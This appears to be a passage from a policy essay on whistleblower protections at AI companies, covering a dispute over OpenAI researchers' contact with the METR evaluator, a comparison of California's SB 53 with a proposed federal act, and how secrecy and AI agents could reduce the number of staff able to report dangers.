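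The researchers gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

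Altman had made that promise less than three weeks before the dismissals became public. The timing is awkward for OpenAI but doesn't settle who is right. A company can reasonably insist that employees follow procedures, even with an evaluator it has invited, since an evaluator doesn't need customer data or the details of every training method. The three may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their jobs required. Without knowing what they shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a necessary rule or used it to get rid of critics.

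The case exposes a weakness in voluntary evaluation. METR can read what a developer gives it, but it often needs an employee to point out what is missing. If employees think that speaking frankly with an evaluator could cost them their jobs, they will send only material that managers have approved. Embedded evaluators would then learn less than their access suggests, even if nobody ordered employees to hide anything.

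### Who may report what, and to whom

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected some AI company employees who report dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties proposed a broader federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

| | SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
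| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for frontier developers | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let somebody steal AI technology |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress or a manager |

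In both cases the employee needs a reasonable belief, not proof. Under SB 53, a developer may not use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a protected report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That rule would matter in a dispute like OpenAI's, where the two sides disagree about the motive.

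But SB 53 would probably not have protected the contact with METR. Even if the researchers' jobs counted as risk management, METR is a private organisation and isn't on the law's list of permitted recipients. The federal bill doesn't list outside evaluators either. Legislators could fix this by adding evaluators and auditors who meet set standards for independence and security. Otherwise, an employee who wants legal protection must go to a government office that may understand the problem less well than METR does.

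### Whether an employee could report a withheld model

The developer in the earlier example has a security model far ahead of anything on sale and uses it only for its own products. Suppose an engineer there thinks the company is gaining too much power. Nobody is in danger, and the company has followed its safety framework and filed its summaries with California.

SB 53 would not protect the engineer for reporting this, because a large competitive advantage is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The engineer may not be eligible anyway, since the law covers only employees whose jobs involve managing such risks. A separate California statute protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, but keeping a lawful model in-house is not a breach.

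The federal bill would cover the engineer, but it is not clear that it would cover the complaint. The engineer would have to describe the company's lead as a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A report that executives were planning to use the model against an election or a regulator might meet that standard, but an accurate report that the company was a year ahead of its rivals and had told nobody would not.

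In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind predicted this problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let employees raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements that put departing employees' vested shares at risk if they criticised the company.

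A protected report can add little when the government already knows about the problem, as it did with the cryptographic weaknesses. If an Anthropic employee had thought in October that hospitals deserved a warning, a report to a federal authority might have repeated what officials had already heard, because Anthropic consulted the government about its findings. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have protected the employee for telling a hospital or a newspaper. Members of Congress might have pressed the NSA to act sooner, but only the federal bill lists Congress as a recipient of protected reports.

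Legislators could close part of the gap by requiring developers to report their internal models' capabilities to regulators. If the law required test scores, for example, an employee could report a missing or false score as an ordinary violation, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Whistleblower protection is therefore much more useful when companies have a legal duty to disclose.

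### Fewer people who could speak

Companies can reduce all these risks by telling fewer employees about their best work. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of letting it slip in any week, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people keep it for *w* weeks is

0.99^(*n* × *w*)

If each person who knew a secret had an independent 1% chance of leaking it each week, a hundred people would keep it for four weeks about 2% of the time, while ten people would do so about 67% of the time. The 1% is invented, and people who share a secret influence one another, but the number of people matters a great deal under any similar assumption. Dividing a project into compartments also reduces what each departing researcher can take with them, but colleagues who can't compare notes repeat one another's mistakes.

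Companies have good reasons to tighten security. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. A company can stop spies from copying weights without stopping employees from describing a danger to a regulator. But access logs and message monitoring would also help it identify an anonymous source, and it could justify them entirely as protection against theft.

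Government secrecy adds criminal penalties for leaks. The NSA is considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptographic work. A cleared employee who gives classified information to a journalist can go to prison, and even a lawful complaint must go through approved channels such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, supports letting the government set the rules for this research because he thinks it is best placed to do so. He also warns that stopping the research leaves the country unaware of which systems will fail next. VandeHei reports that the NSA has already privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models.

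AI could weaken these routes further by doing the work of the people who might leave or speak. Davidson and colleagues raised this concern about weapons research with no human staff to object. A team of fifty researchers can lose members to rivals and may include someone willing to call the attorney general. If five people supervise AI agents doing the same work, fewer people understand the work, and each of them has more to lose. An AI agent can't resign and take its experience to a competitor, and whistleblower laws don't protect it.

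AI agents do leave records, however. Their prompts, code and experimental results can show what a project was for, and if the logs are complete, an investigator with a subpoena doesn't need a witness to know where to start. But the company decides how long to keep these records unless a law sets a minimum, and someone outside the company still has to know that there is something to ask for.
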